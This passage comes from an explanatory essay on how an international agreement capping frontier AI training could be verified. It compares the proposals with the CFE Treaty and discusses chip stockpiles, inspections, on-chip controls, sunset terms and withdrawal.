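| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | They depend on people's willingness to talk |
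| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Proving how a developer trained a model | Needs research | The methods are not yet secure and efficient enough |

Ansari cites estimates that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if work had begun in April 2026, the controls would not be in general use before late 2031. Until then, an agreement would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, power meters and switched-off chips.

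These methods could probably show whether a very large declared data centre was idle or busy, but they are much less suited to enforcing the draft's low ceiling. Baker and colleagues studied only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. On the assumptions used above, 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about four times as many operations as the draft allows. A developer could therefore break the ban with a project too small for these methods to detect reliably. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would be easier to verify but would leave less margin before a model became dangerous.

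Ansari argues that chips do not have to be completely tamper-proof. A state with specialised laboratories could defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing so for thousands would be slow and expensive. It might be enough for tampering to leave marks that inspectors could find later. That would work well for an agreement that punishes violations over time, but would help less in a race where a single successful run might be decisive.

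### The equivalents of the Urals and the navy

Barnett warns that a government expecting limits on AI could stockpile chips in secret or in countries outside the agreement. The Soviet Union did something similar before signing the CFE Treaty, when it moved tanks and other weapons beyond the Urals. Hidden chips would be a greater danger than the tanks were, because they could be used to train a model where they were stored, without having to be moved back first, as the tanks did.

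Governments have one advantage over the negotiators of 1990, because chip makers and distributors keep sales records. The draft would use several years of those records to look for missing chips, so moving chips just before signature would not remove them from the count. But smuggling leaves gaps in the records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them in one cluster could reach the draft's ceiling in about seven hours.

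The equivalent of transferring army divisions to the navy would be handing a data centre to the army or an intelligence agency, or describing its work as something other than AI training. The draft guards against both by counting any cluster above the limit, whoever owns it, and by defining training as any process that adjusts a model's parameters. It also counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify that the owner has destroyed them.

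But the draft would allow less physical access to military and other sensitive data centres, a weakness similar to the one the 1991 settlement left for Soviet naval units. This would give governments a reason to call more of their data centres sensitive.

Challenge inspections are supposed to deal with suspected cheating. Under the draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council must first agree by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave this decision to a majority of a 15-member council. That rule would have been harder to abuse, though great powers might have been less willing to accept it.

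### What inspections would reveal

Because tanks are large, CFE inspectors could count them without seeing many secrets. AI inspectors lack that advantage, since finding out whether a cluster is training a forbidden model may require knowing how its chips are connected, how hard they are working and what they are computing.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Even limited compliance data could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, especially if a rival combined it with satellite images and hiring records. The inspected country would therefore share less. Its rival would then have more doubts and demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying.

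Such a dispute can end in a partial agreement, as the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban did. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

One response is to design checks that reveal only whether a country is complying. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which the two sides would jointly secure a small, separate cluster and use it to rerun parts of a declared training run. If the results matched, the inspectors would have evidence that the declaration was accurate without taking away the model or its data. Daley calls the underlying requirement *filterability*, meaning that the inspected country must be able to confirm for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed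 on.

Daley reports that researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley suggests that the two countries test the methods together before they negotiate limits. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would pass everything it learned to both the United States and China, whereas the version on the book's website would have kept information about declared training runs confidential unless the agency found a violation. Full access would let each power check the other's compliance for itself, which may be necessary when neither trusts an international agency, but it would also give each a detailed view of the other's data centres. The ban would at least leave less to learn about new training methods,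 since larger permitted runs could use only approved techniques.

Daley also considers a weaker agreement in which countries would declare large training runs and let others monitor them, without accepting a ceiling. This resembles the CFE Treaty's notifications without its limits. It would appeal to governments that feared a surprise more than they hoped to win, but a leader who expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to join. The warning would also have to come early, because inspectors who discovered a run only after its owner had copied the finished model would have what Daley calls "information, not a warning".

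### Relaxing the limits and leaving the agreement

A ceiling low enough to be safe would also hold back useful AI, so governments would want to know when they could raise it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement. None included a condition for ending its limits once they had served their purpose. The CFE mandate also lacked a test for whether its goal had been met.

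Finke considers several tests for when to relax limits on AI. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but this would be little evidence that stronger models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. They could ask a council of experts, but might not accept its judgement. Finke therefore recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

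A fixed term would force governments to update the agreement, which the members of the CFE Treaty failed to do with theirs. But developers would also know the end date, and a company that expected the limits to expire could spend the last year preparing its largest training run.

The proposals differ more sharply on withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken so far. This would let members leave soon enough to stay ahead of an outside country that had started to catch up. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing country would have to give up or destroy its larger clusters and chip-making equipment.

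For countries worried about a surprise attack, what happens to a departing country's chips matters more than how much notice it gives. A country that kept 10,000 chips could exceed the draft's ceiling three days after its obligations ended, but a government that left because it feared for its security would be unlikely to hand them over. Scher and colleagues mention the option of off switches controlled by both powers, which would not depend on that government's cooperation. The switches would have to be in place before any country wanted to leave, and many governments would refuse to give foreigners that power over their data centres.

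The draft's article on leaving covers only withdrawal, so a government could remain a member, as Russia did in the CFE Treaty after 2007, but stop updating its register and send the inspectors home. The other members could call this a violation and impose sanctions, but if the country had a large data centre, they might have only hours or days before it completed a forbidden run.
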